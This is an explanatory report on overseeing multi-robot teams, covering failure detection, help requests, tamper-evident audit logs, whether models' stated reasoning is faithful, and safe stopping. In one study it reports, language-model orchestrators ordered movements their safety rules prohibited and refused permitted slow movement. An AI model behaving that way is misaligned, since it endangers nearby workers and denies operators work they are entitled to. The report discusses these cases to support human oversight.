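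The orchestrator has to catch bad instructions because the action model often doesn't. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight action models on simulated tasks with a false or impossible premise, such as an object that wasn't there. The models completed the original task between 17.3 and 56.2 percentage points less often than when the premise was valid. In many of the failed runs, the arm still moved towards the original target and failed later, so the drop is not reliable evidence of caution. Telling the models to check the premise first didn't reliably prevent these movements, and some models then did worse on valid tasks.

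### ARMADA

A robot can also ask for help after something goes wrong. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots work at once and call a person only when a detector raises an alarm.

The detector, called FLOAT, compares the current run with recordings of people doing the same task by remote control. It compares the features that the action model computes from the images, not the images themselves. A method called optimal transport matches the moments of the current run with those of each recording so that the total difference is as small as possible. The failure score is the total difference from the closest recording. Because FLOAT compares whole sequences, a brief oddity raises the score less than a lasting departure from the recordings. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of successful runs.

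After an alarm, the robot may need to return to an earlier position before a person can help. ARMADA looks for the latest earlier moment when the score was no more than a fifth of its current value and returns the arm to its position at that time. Meanwhile, a person restores the scene by hand, for example by putting spilled marbles back in their cup. The robot's request goes into a shared queue. The next free operator takes the oldest request, controls the arm until the problem is solved, and hands control back. The system later trains the action model on the recorded corrections.

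Yu and colleagues tested the FLOAT detector on four real tasks: pouring marbles, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They report an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95%, more than 20% higher than the best earlier detector they tried.

| Task | Failed runs detected | Successful runs left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles | 97.8% | 91.3% | 94.5% |
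| Hanging a mug | 78.0% | 82.5% | 80.2% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported average, because even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%. The mug results are still a useful warning, since FLOAT missed more than one in five failed runs and called a person during about one in six successful runs.

Over three rounds of work, with training after the first two, the action model's average success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points. This was more than four times the gain with Sirius, an earlier system that needs a person to watch full time. The gains were noticeably smaller without rewinding.

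The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA and 8.8 with Sirius. ARMADA had more room to improve because it needed more intervention in the first round, since rewinding requires human help. Still, the result shows that a robot can need less help as it learns from the help it gets.

The multi-robot test doesn't show how many robots one person could supervise, because it used three arms folding towels, far fewer than the fan-out formula would give for a robot that rarely needs help. Yu and colleagues also found that FLOAT could be slow to detect early failures, and that an unusually long but successful grasp could trigger an alarm.

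### What a good request for help contains

When a supervisor spends less time on each answer, waiting time can fall by a much larger proportion. With eight robots that each ask a question every 20 minutes and keep working while they wait, cutting the time per answer from 2 minutes to 1 reduces the average wait from 8 minutes to 40 seconds.

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts, and a good request can shorten each one.

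| What the supervisor has to do | What the request should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which robot to help | Urgency, and what happens without an answer | The arm is empty and can wait ten minutes |
| Understand the situation | The task, recent attempts and a new picture with its time | Tray 14, slot 3, two failed grasps, picture from 10:02:10 |
| Solve the problem | What the robot has observed, what it infers and what it doesn't know | The bearing looks seated, but the tray is 200 grams too light |
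| Give the answer | A short list of actions, including "none of these" | Take another picture, replace the bearing, take control, none of these |

Olsen and Wood found that when people controlled several robots, giving commands was a minor part of their total effort. A faster joystick would therefore help less than a clear picture of the robot's situation and a record of what it had already tried.

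The supervisor should also see urgent requests first. ARMADA's queue serves the oldest request first, which is fair but could leave an arm holding a heavy part while the supervisor answers an earlier question about a bolt. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* that attending to high-priority tasks too late can make a system less effective and may even be catastrophic.

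It is less clear whether a robot's request to its supervisor should recommend an answer. A recommendation saves time on routine questions but also encourages supervisors to approve without checking. One compromise would be to show it for choices the robot can undo, such as taking another picture, and hide it for choices it can't undo, such as scrapping a part. If nobody answers, the robot should keep waiting in a safe state and not treat silence as approval.

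### Will robots always need supervisors?

One view is that the need for supervision is temporary. Each correction can become training data, as in ARMADA, so robots should request help less often as they improve. Fan-out would then rise as neglect time grows and interaction time shrinks, and one person could supervise more robots every year. Yu and colleagues describe their reliance on people to reset the scene as a temporary solution, and hope that later systems will reset it automatically.

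The other view is that people will always have a role, because someone has to decide what the robots are for. Olsen and Goodrich call fully autonomous robots "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal" and argue that people want robots that do what they ask, when they ask. A robot can't learn from training which of two customers should get the last bearing if the company hasn't decided. Some technical problems may also persist. After ARMADA's training, the remaining failures came mainly from misjudging things such as a mug's rotation, and Yu and colleagues doubt that more human corrections can fully solve this problem.

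The two views mostly concern different kinds of help. Better robots should need a person to free a stuck bearing less often, but a company may still want a person to choose between customers.

More reliable robots could also make shared faults harder to recover from. If each robot requests help every 20 minutes and each request takes 2 minutes to answer, a supervisor with seven robots is busy 70% of the time. If all seven fail at once, the last one waits 12 minutes. If the robots improve until they request help only every 200 minutes, the company can give the same supervisor 70 of them without making the supervisor any busier. But if all 70 fail at once, the last one waits 2 hours and 18 minutes, and the supervisor has had little recent practice with any one of them.

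## What must be recorded so that people can inspect and audit the robots?

A supervisor overseeing 70 robots won't have seen most of the mistakes that a customer or manager later asks about. Finding out what happened depends on what the robots and their software recorded at the time.

### Who uses the records

| Reader | Main question | What they need | How much detail they can use |
|---|---|---|---|
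| Supervisor, during the work | Does anything need me now? | Each robot's task, its last confirmed step and any open request | One line per robot, with a picture on demand |
| Engineer, afterwards | Which component caused the error? | Every input, output, tool call and software version, in order | Almost everything, if search tools come with it |
| Outside investigator | What happened, and can I trust this record? | A complete record of the period around the event, and evidence that nobody has altered it | Hours of data, in a documented format |

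The supervisor's screen should show the evidence for each judgement. If it reads "tray 14 judged packed from one picture, not weighed" instead of "tray 14 packed", the supervisor can see why the tray might need checking. That line would be hard to find if the screen also showed the full engineering trace, which has thousands of others. An outside investigator does need the full trace, because a summary is weak evidence if the company that wrote it may be at fault.

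*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides record-keeping for AI agents among several parties. Developers build the logging, which includes plans the agent rejected. The organisation that deploys the agent protects and monitors the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer has to keep their records coherent. In the packing cell, that is the company running the orchestrator, even if the arm, the mobile robot and the inventory system come from three suppliers.

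### The minimum record for one decision

The false "tray complete" entry described earlier began at 10:00, when the bearing slipped and the system recorded slot 3 as full. A useful record of that decision would look like this.

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised time | 10:00:05 | The order of events on different machines |
| Instruction | "Place the bearing in slot 3" | Whether the plan or its execution was wrong |
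| Sensor evidence | Camera frame from 10:00:04, gripper width over the previous five seconds | What a person would have concluded |
| Model and software versions | Orchestrator, action model and success detector, with their settings | Which other robots may have the same fault |
| Shared entries read | Tray 14, version 4 | What the orchestrator had to go on |
| Tool call and reply | "Place", with its request number; "motion finished" | Whether the arm reported a movement or a result |
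| Success judgement | Full, 90% confidence, from the camera frame alone | Which check failed |
| Attempt number | 1 | Whether earlier attempts had changed the scene |
| Human input | None | Whether a person approved or corrected anything |
| Shared entries written | Tray 14, version 5 | Which later decisions relied on this one |

The record of human input needs more detail than "Approved by supervisor". *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) argues for recording who proposed, approved, rejected or corrected an action, with links to the supporting evidence. Such a record would show whether a supervisor chose an answer or accepted the robot's suggestion.

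Engineers also need a record of which entries each step read and wrote, because one event can follow another without depending on it. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents software that infers the dependencies between an agent's tool calls from a chronological log, but the paper has no benchmark with known answers for checking those inferences. It is safer for the packing cell to save each dependency as it occurs.

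### Reconstructing the false "tray complete" entry

A log of final results would record only that tray 14 was complete, one bearing was used, tray 15 was complete, and delivery was blocked because the stand was occupied. An auditor would probably suspect the mobile robot or the stand first. Even a stock count might not reveal the problem, because two bearings have left the shelf and the totals agree once the inventory system also deducts one for tray 15.

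With the full record, an engineer can work backwards from the blocked delivery. The bearing on the stand was meant for tray 15, but tray 15 has a bearing. The arm's tool calls show that it took the one in tray 15 from the bench. The last bearing the arm had handled at the bench was the one for tray 14, and the gripper readings show the fingers closing on nothing at 10:00:02, before the arm reached the slot. The success detector then assessed slot 3 from a frame in which the arm hid the slot.

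The mobile robot's message, "complete tray collected", lists version 5 of the tray's entry as its source and includes no picture. The inventory deduction relied on the same entry.

The engineer can now recall tray 14, correct the stock list and search for every other slot that the same detector judged while the arm blocked its view. The engineer couldn't do that search with a log of only the final results. Even the full record may not explain why the bearing slipped, since oil on the part and a worn gripper pad could produce the same readings.

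*Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes software for this kind of reconstruction. Every change to the scene record gets a revision number, and each entry can point to the observation behind it. The software starts from an early snapshot and reapplies the changes in sequence to recover what the record contained at any decision. It recovered the final state exactly in all 103 simulated humanoid test runs. It replays only the scene record, so finding out how a model would respond to that record again requires running the model.

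### CoreSense

Robots can also use records of past failures to guide new decisions, which creates a further risk that they will rely on a record that is wrong or no longer applies. Suppose the arm has a record of a bearing slipping last week. That failure may be relevant today, but it may have involved a different part or a gripper pad that someone has since replaced, or the report may have been mistaken.

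Li (2026), in *CoreSense*, treats such memories as evidence, not as instructions. Each claim carries its source, time, scope and a measure of support. A component called the belief gate then makes four checks in order:

1. Does the claim concern this task and object?
2. Which source takes precedence? A current, authoritative observation can settle an older disagreement, but a model's inference can't silently override a conflicting observation.
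3. Is the claim recent enough?
4. Do any claims still conflict, and is there enough support to act?

The gate lets the robot proceed only if a supported claim remains and nothing contradicts it. If the evidence is old or incomplete, the gate requests another look. If a serious conflict remains, it abstains or passes the decision on. The gate saves the identifiers of the past episodes, the claims it used, the reasons for its decision, and fingerprints of the input and settings.

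Li tested parts of the system on constructed records, recordings from real robots and a simulation, but did not use it to control a physical robot. The table shows how often the system allowed an action it should have withheld and how often it blocked a normal case.

| Test | Evidence available | Wrongly allowed | Normal cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable handling | Constructed records | 0% (20% without the gate) | 0% |
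| BotFails-200 | Labels from real runs, with some planted conflicts | 0% (40% without the gate) | 0% (20% without the gate) |
| BotFails-Raw-40 | A vision-language model's reading of real camera frames | 0% | 100% |
| The same runs, allowing a second camera view | As above | 30% | 60% |
| Protective stops on a UR3 arm | Recorded currents, speeds and temperatures | 0% | 36.1% |
| Lost grip on a UR3 arm | As above | 16.7% | 69.7% |
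| Simulated grasps | Simulated physical and visual signals | 4.7% | 0% |

The perfect scores in the first two rows mainly confirm that the rules work as written, because the gate received labels or constructed facts and didn't have to interpret a scene. Its rules for handling conflicts can't compensate for misread scenes. When the gate relied on a vision model that judged only 22 of 40 runs correctly, it blocked every normal run. Choosing a confidence threshold on separate data produced the same result.

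The simulated result looks better, but the system still allowed 14 of 300 faults. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.7%, above the 5% limit Li had set. Every decision record was complete, meaning that it had all the required fields, but its contents could still be false.

Li acknowledges that one person built both the system and the benchmark, that no experiment measured whether a robot recovered, and that the tests don't cover what people do after the gate passes them a decision. Li presents CoreSense as a way to make decisions auditable, not as certified safety.

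### The robot flight recorder

Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958 to give accident investigators evidence. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argued that investigators would need these records to establish how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible.

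A recorder needs to keep enough history to include the cause of a failure. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. In the packing cell, eight minutes passed between the slip and the blocked delivery, so a 30-second recorder would have overwritten the data from the slip. A recorder that saved data only after a collision would have saved nothing, because no collision occurred.

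*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The standard's fields include the commanded and actual position of each motor, sensor readings, camera stills, user commands, and a code for each decision, with a reason. Each operational record contains both the recorder's time and the robot's, because their clocks may differ. When the storage is full, new records replace the oldest.

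The draft would need two changes for the packing cell. The decision field, which is optional, should be required. The suggested intervals, two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and perhaps ten for camera images, are too long to catch every slip, so the cell should also save data at every grasp, release and success judgement.

In the draft, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording doesn't affect the robot. This is hard in practice. *ros2probe* (2026) reports that the standard recording tools for ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework, join the robot's network as participants, which disturbs the system they are recording.

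### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. The standard was published in March 2022 and is available for free (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft version, which has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The levels for accident investigators are summarized below, and each includes all lower levels.

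| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the surroundings before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

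At level 2, the packing cell's log could show that the bearing slipped, but not why the orchestrator released the tray. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* similarly criticizes simple recorders in driverless cars, whose data showed what had gone wrong but not why.

Readers learn little from a claim of compliance that omits the level and the group. Under the draft, a system complied if it reached level 1 for any one of the five groups, so a robot with a suitable user manual could comply without keeping a log.

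### Trying the recorder in mock accidents

The researchers behind the ethical black box have since built and tested several. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO. In July 2022, RoboTIPS, the project developing the black box, staged and investigated an accident involving a Pepper care robot.

A later trial shows the uses and limits of such a log more clearly. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, had volunteers act out two accidents in a warehouse. In the first, a man wearing a powered exoskeleton argued with a colleague, who fell. In the second, the same man was lifting a box alone when it dropped and hit his face. Two investigators who hadn't seen the events interviewed the witnesses and examined a log of 12 values a second.

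In the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were much less sure about the first accident. The log showed no arm movement during the argument, which suggested that the wearer hadn't pushed his colleague, but a fault had stopped the log from recording muscle-sensor data that day.

The investigators found the raw data hard to interpret and asked for a way to play it back. They also recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on, because a row of zeros could otherwise mean that the robot is not running or that the recorder is broken. They warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

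More recent designs record more about each decision. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, which records the alternatives a robot considered and what would have changed its choice. For example, when a simulated warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, TRACE recorded that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away.

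Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions could be reconstructed, but also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%. Both figures measure whether the log contained an action, alternatives and a reason, and no investigator tried to solve a case using the log.

### Does a robot's stated reasoning explain its action?

Level 4 of IEEE 7001 requires a record of the reasons for a robot's decisions. For a controller that follows written rules, the recorded reason can be the rule that applied. Many newer models instead write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not be a reliable explanation to log.

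The reasoning text a robot generates can improve its performance without reflecting the process that produced its action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance and "faithful" if it reflects that process.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a test on DeepThinkVLA, an action model that reasons in words. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning and let the robot continue. It succeeded 89.0% of the time with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with no reasoning. Changing the text affected the robot's movements, which differed from the originals in 18.6% of comparisons when the reasoning was removed and 22.2% when it was gibberish. But correcting the text didn't reliably produce the corresponding change in behaviour, so reading the text would be a poor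 way to find out why the arm moved.

Foutter and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a driving model. They compared versions from before and after a round of training on 200 road scenes. The planned path often improved even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also point out that reasoning can match the scene and the action perfectly without having caused the action, because the model may have arrived at the action some other way.

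Another method, used in *Fast ECoT* (2025), is to interrupt the model's reasoning after each step, make it act, and compare that action with its final one. If stopping early barely changes the action, the remaining steps probably had little influence. Scores were generally lower when the model reasoned and moved at the same time, perhaps because the text lagged behind changes in the scene.

What a robot does can differ from even a faithful plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) addresses this by comparing the written plan with the physical outcome of the robot's movements. The log must therefore include both the plan and sensor readings of the outcome.

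### Replaying a decision with one thing changed

Foutter and colleagues edit the picture to test whether a driving model's stated reason caused its action. If the stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, the model should stay in its lane when the tree is removed.

The packing company could do the same with its orchestrator's false judgement that "the bearing is visible in slot 3". Engineers would run the saved input 20 times, because the model's answers can vary, and then repeat the test with one change at a time. The results here are invented.

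| Input | Times the model answered "full" |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Original, but with a clear picture of an empty slot | 17 of 20 |
| Original, but without the arm's "motion finished" reply | 3 of 20 |

These results would suggest that the judgement depended on the arm's reply and hardly on the picture, whatever reason the model wrote. The fix would be to leave that reply out of the input when the model judges the slot.

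Such a test is stronger evidence than the model's own explanation, but it only shows how the model tends to respond and can't establish exactly what happened at 10:00. An edited picture may also look unnatural enough to change the answer for an unrelated reason. The engineers need the same version of the model to run the test, so after Google retired ER 1.6, its former users could no longer test its decisions this way.

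The evidence against trusting stated reasoning comes from action models, including one for driving. An orchestrator's stated reasoning may be more or less faithful than theirs. The packing company should still save it, labelled as model output. If the text describes a visible bearing but the picture shows only the arm, the engineer can start by investigating that contradiction.

### Detecting changes to the log

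*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for robots to keep tamper-evident records of what they perceived, decided and did. Tamper evidence matters because someone may have a motive to edit the records after an injury. The paper also notes that the car industry already has traceability rules for vehicle software.

*Traceable World State* uses a hash chain. The software calculates a fingerprint for each record, a short code that changes if the record's contents or the previous record's fingerprint change. If someone changes a 10:00 entry from "full" to "empty", the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they recalculate that fingerprint, the next record no longer matches its own.

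For each of the 103 simulated runs, Li altered one record, deleted one, swapped two and duplicated one, each in a separate copy of the log. The software detected all 412 changes and needed 1.72% more storage than a plain log. The plain log had no integrity checks and detected none of the changes, so this test doesn't show how the software compares with other protected logs.

Someone who controls the whole log can still recalculate the chain from the beginning, or delete the last few records, without breaking any links. The packing cell could guard against this by sending its latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its insurer, every few minutes. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the work, but a rewritten log would not match it.

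The prototype isn't ready for a busy robot cell. It allows only one program to write to the log, and it rechecks the entire chain before adding each record. Adding 500 records one by one took about 52 seconds. A robot that made ten decisions a second would produce 500 records in 50 seconds, so the log would fall slightly behind, and the delay would grow as the log got longer.

A hash chain also can't show that an entry was correct when it was recorded. The entry "slot 3 full" could have an intact fingerprint and still be wrong. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) likewise points out that encryption and authentication protect a robot's message in transit but don't establish that it matches the robot's physical situation.

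### Storage, privacy and access

Decision records take far less space than video. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, or 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day for a robot that makes ten decisions a second. A single camera recording at 5 megabits a second would produce about 54 gigabytes a day. Six months of decision records would fit on one ordinary disk for the packing cell's two robots, but would exceed 30 million gigabytes before compression for 100,000 robots.

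Temel proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours, then keeping it only for decisions that the system has flagged, with summaries of the rest. That would work for a collision, which people notice at once. But the system doesn't flag a silent failure, and a customer might not report the missing bearing for a week. The packing cell should keep the picture and weight used for each success judgement until customers can no longer return the tray. At six pictures of 300 kilobytes per tray, 500 trays a day would need less than a gigabyte of storage a day.

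The records can also compromise people's privacy, since they may contain workers' faces, customers' orders and the supervisor's decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that logging systems support redaction, limits on how long they keep data, or summaries in place of full contents. Deleting a picture from a hash chain would look like tampering. If the chain holds only the picture's hash and the picture is stored elsewhere, the company can delete the picture and leave the chain intact.

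Each reader should have access only to the records their job requires. The supervisor needs those of the current work, and engineers need traces with faces blurred where possible. An investigator should get a complete copy of the records for the relevant period, along with their digital fingerprints held outside the company. The robots should be able to add records but not change them, and the system should log every time a person opens a record.

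Managers are a harder case because the same log shows how long supervisors took to answer each request. If the company ranks supervisors by speed, they have a reason to approve requests without opening the picture. It would be better to keep those times out of performance reviews and use them only to investigate errors and plan staffing.

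## How can a person stop or redirect a robot team safely?

A supervisor can use a log to understand a mistake afterwards, but one who sees a robot arm reaching for the wrong tray has to act while it is moving. A sudden stop isn't always the safest response, because it can make a robot drop its load or fall.

### From a correction to a team stop

Here is a possible set of rules for the packing cell, from the mildest intervention to the most drastic.

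| Intervention | Who may use it | Shared tasks | Pending tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Anyone trained to work in the cell | Recheck entries that relied on the old fact | Cancel those that relied on it and haven't started |
| Change the goal | The supervisor | Close or reassign open steps and release reserved parts | Cancel those for the old goal, and bring any movement to a safe end |
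| Pause a task | The supervisor | Keep the same owner, so that no other robot takes over | Send no new ones, but record replies that still arrive |
| Take manual control | One trained person with a key or code | That person owns the task, and other robots keep clear | Block the orchestrator's commands to that robot |
| Stop one robot | Anyone nearby | Hold its tasks, and stop any robot that shares its load | Discard its movement commands and check what happened to its other requests |
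| Stop the team | Anyone nearby | Freeze everything until a person has inspected the cell | Discard all movement commands and check all other requests |

Anyone may stop a robot, because a needless stop usually wastes only a few minutes, but far fewer people should be able to restart one.

A supervisor's correction can make a robot move. If the supervisor changes slot 3 from "full" to "empty" while leaning over the tray, the arm may immediately try to fill it. The system should delay any movement that a correction triggers until the supervisor confirms it.

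A new goal may also take effect late. Google DeepMind advertises that users can redirect a robot in everyday language while it is acting. But ER 2 waits for "blocking" actions to finish, so the developer's program needs its own way to cancel a movement. *VoLo* (2026) describes an orchestrator that monitors while a tool runs and can halt the tool partway through, then hold the robot still while it plans the next step.

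Pausing conflicts with the expiring claims described earlier. If the arm's claim on tray 14 expires during a long pause, the mobile robot might drive away with a half-packed tray. The pause should suspend the countdown to expiry as well as the work.

Manual control needs a trained person. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, requires skilled staff for the manual modes used to set up and program a robot. It also requires a lockable switch, or an equally safe alternative, for selecting a mode. The safety functions should stay on, because people also make mistakes. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter for a humanoid that a person controls through a virtual-reality headset. The filter passes safe commands unchanged but keeps the robot's tool away from every switch except the chosen one. The operators reported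 success in 10 of 12 attempts on a real robot, and the robot never operated a wrong switch. In simulation, all nine runs with the filter ended safely, compared with five of nine without it.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. The table includes typical uses given by Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms.

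| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A fault, or a movement beyond a safety limit |
| 1 | The robot stops under control, then power goes off | Emergency stop |
| 2 | The robot stops under control, and power stays on to hold its position | Protective stop |

A category 0 stop works even if the motor control has failed, but the arm may not stop where people expect. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* adds that category 0 stops can wear out the joint brakes and advises using them only when unavoidable.

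A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button, while a safety function triggers a protective stop. ManualsLib's *Robot stopping functions*, a copy of an ABB manual, warns that an emergency stop can't substitute for other safeguards. An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time, and the person in danger may be alone.

Either kind of stop can create a new hazard. According to Techman Robot's *Safety Manual*, an emergency stop cuts power to the gripper and may make it drop the part. The packing arm should therefore have a gripper that stays closed without power. An arm that holds its position can also keep someone's hand trapped, so staff need a safe way to release the brakes and push the arm aside.

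### Robots that need power to stand

An ordinary robot arm usually becomes safer when it loses power, but a walking humanoid falls over. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report from a Chicago trade show, carried by Mint. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told the reporter that such a robot "can fall over and crush you".

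A conventional machine at rest stays safe without electricity or software, but a humanoid's safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only while its motors and balancing software work. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this difference the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

Reaching that state takes time. If the stop signal arrives while the robot has one foot in the air, it generally has to put the foot down before it can stand still. A very abrupt stop can knock the robot off balance, so the shortest stop is not always the safest. Engineers have to allow for the signal arriving at the worst point in a step.

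The standstill also doesn't fit the stop categories well. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but the power stays on afterwards, which is closer to category 2. CSDN's *Stop Categories*, a repost of a safety guide, explains that several major standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. A humanoid might meet these standards by sitting or kneeling before the power goes off, if it had enough time and space.

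Ding and colleagues at Siemens show how this affects safety calculations. In a Siemens reference design, an emergency stop uses two electrical switches to cut a machine's power. Its estimated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous operation. The researchers have no such figure for their humanoid, because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails dangerously.

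Some developers change the robot's body instead. Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate puts its robot's battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the center of gravity low. Wheels would avoid most of the problem in the packing cell, where the floor is flat.

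### Two robots carrying one load

Suppose two mobile robots carry a long steel rail at half a metre a second. If one stops 0.2 seconds before the other, the distance between them changes by about 10 centimetres. The rail may slip out of a gripper or push one of the robots over.

The robots therefore need a common stop signal and have to slow down together. A category 0 stop in only one of them would be dangerous, because its partner would keep moving and its own arm could leave its path. If one robot has to lose power at once, the other should stop too, and a cradle or a gripper that locks without power should support the rail. Both robots should slow at a rate the one with the weaker brakes can match, so the pair needs more stopping distance than the robot with the stronger brakes would alone.

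Lowering the rail can be unsafe because someone's foot may be underneath. The robots should normally hold it still until a person or a safety-rated sensor confirms that the space below is clear. If they can't hold it for long, they need a planned place to set it down.

### Why the stop must not depend on the orchestrator

Safety functions have to work even when the orchestrator is slow, offline or wrong. The stop button and scanner should therefore connect to a separate safety controller that can halt the robots without any input from the orchestrator.

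Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested four language models as orchestrators for a humanoid robot, mostly with text commands and invented sensor readings. In some tests, models ordered movements that their safety rules prohibited, or refused to move when the rules allowed slow movement. In one early run, a model called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive.

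Slow replies were a problem even when the decision was right. GPT-4o-mini, an older cloud model, took a median of 4.4 seconds to reply when it received the full session history, and 5% of its replies took 13 seconds or more. A small model on a local computer took a median of 1.26 seconds.

These delays affect speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops according to its distance from people. The robot must start to react while the gap is at least as long as the distance it and an approaching person will together cover before it stops. If the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, and the robot travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *a*, the minimum gap is 1.6(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

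The table assumes braking at 2 metres per second squared and leaves out any allowance for sensor error.

| Reaction time | Gap at 1 m/s | Gap at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds, for a safety scanner (assumed) | 1.6 m | 0.9 m |
| 1.26 seconds, the local model's median | 4.3 m | 3.1 m |
| 4.4 seconds, GPT-4o-mini's median | 12.5 m | 9.7 m |
| 13 seconds, GPT-4o-mini's slow replies | 34.9 m | 27.8 m |

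These gaps could be overestimates, because a model might send a stop command before it finishes its reply. But even the local model needs a gap of more than four metres at full speed, and few packing cells have that much space.

Bajrami and colleagues suggest that fixed monitors should enforce rules with clear thresholds, while models handle those that depend on context, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first. The orchestrator in the packing cell might detect a leaning stack of boxes that the scanner can't interpret, so it should be able to request a stop, but not to block or release one.

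### A simple controller that overrules a complex one

In a Simplex architecture, a complex program can drive the robot for as long as a simpler controller could still stop it safely. Before each command, the simple controller calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after following that command for one more cycle. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.

Suppose the mobile robot approaches the edge of a loading dock at one metre a second. It needs 25 centimetres to brake, and the controller checks ten times a second, so the robot travels 10 centimetres between checks. At 60 centimetres from the edge, the controller can let the command pass because the robot will still have 50 centimetres at the next check. At 30 centimetres, waiting for the next check would leave only 20, less than the robot needs to brake, so the controller brakes immediately.

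Engineers can verify a rule like this, by testing or mathematical proof, much more thoroughly than they can verify a large model. The result still depends on its assumptions. If oil on the floor doubles the braking distance, the controller will brake too late even though its calculation is correct.

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) applies a similar idea to a team with a Go2 four-legged robot and an SVEA vehicle. A language model reasons about the task, but a separate gate must approve every velocity command. The gate uses reachability analysis, which calculates where a robot could go from its current position and speed. The researchers tested the system with a person walking through the workspace, under speed limits and with an emergency stop available. They caution that these precautions are not a safety certification.

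### NVIDIA's Halos

Halos for Robotics is a set of NVIDIA hardware and software that runs AI and safety functions on the same computer but keeps them partly separate. According to NVIDIA's February 2026 product brief, the main chip contains a "functional safety island", a group of redundant processors with their own power supply and clocks. A separate microcontroller on the circuit board also monitors the system for faults. Regular heartbeat signals between the parts help reveal when one has stopped working.

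NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes two ways to use the system. In "inside-out" safety, the robot's own sensors protect the area around it. Agility is adopting this approach for its humanoid robot, Digit. In "outside-in" safety, cameras mounted around the building watch people and robots, including in places a robot can't see.

In its technical introduction to Halos, NVIDIA explains the outside-in version step by step:

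1. AI software locates people and vehicles in the camera images and reports events, such as a person entering a loading area.
2. Another component watches for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar conditions such as dim light.
3. A third combines reports from several cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A program on the safety island applies fixed rules to these events. It can stop a robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safety restrictions.

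The last option is meant for cases such as an autonomous forklift in a trailer, where its own sensors can mistake the walls or cargo for obstacles. Halos relaxes the forklift's onboard protection when the cameras show no workers in the loading area, and restores it when someone enters or the images become unreliable. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept.

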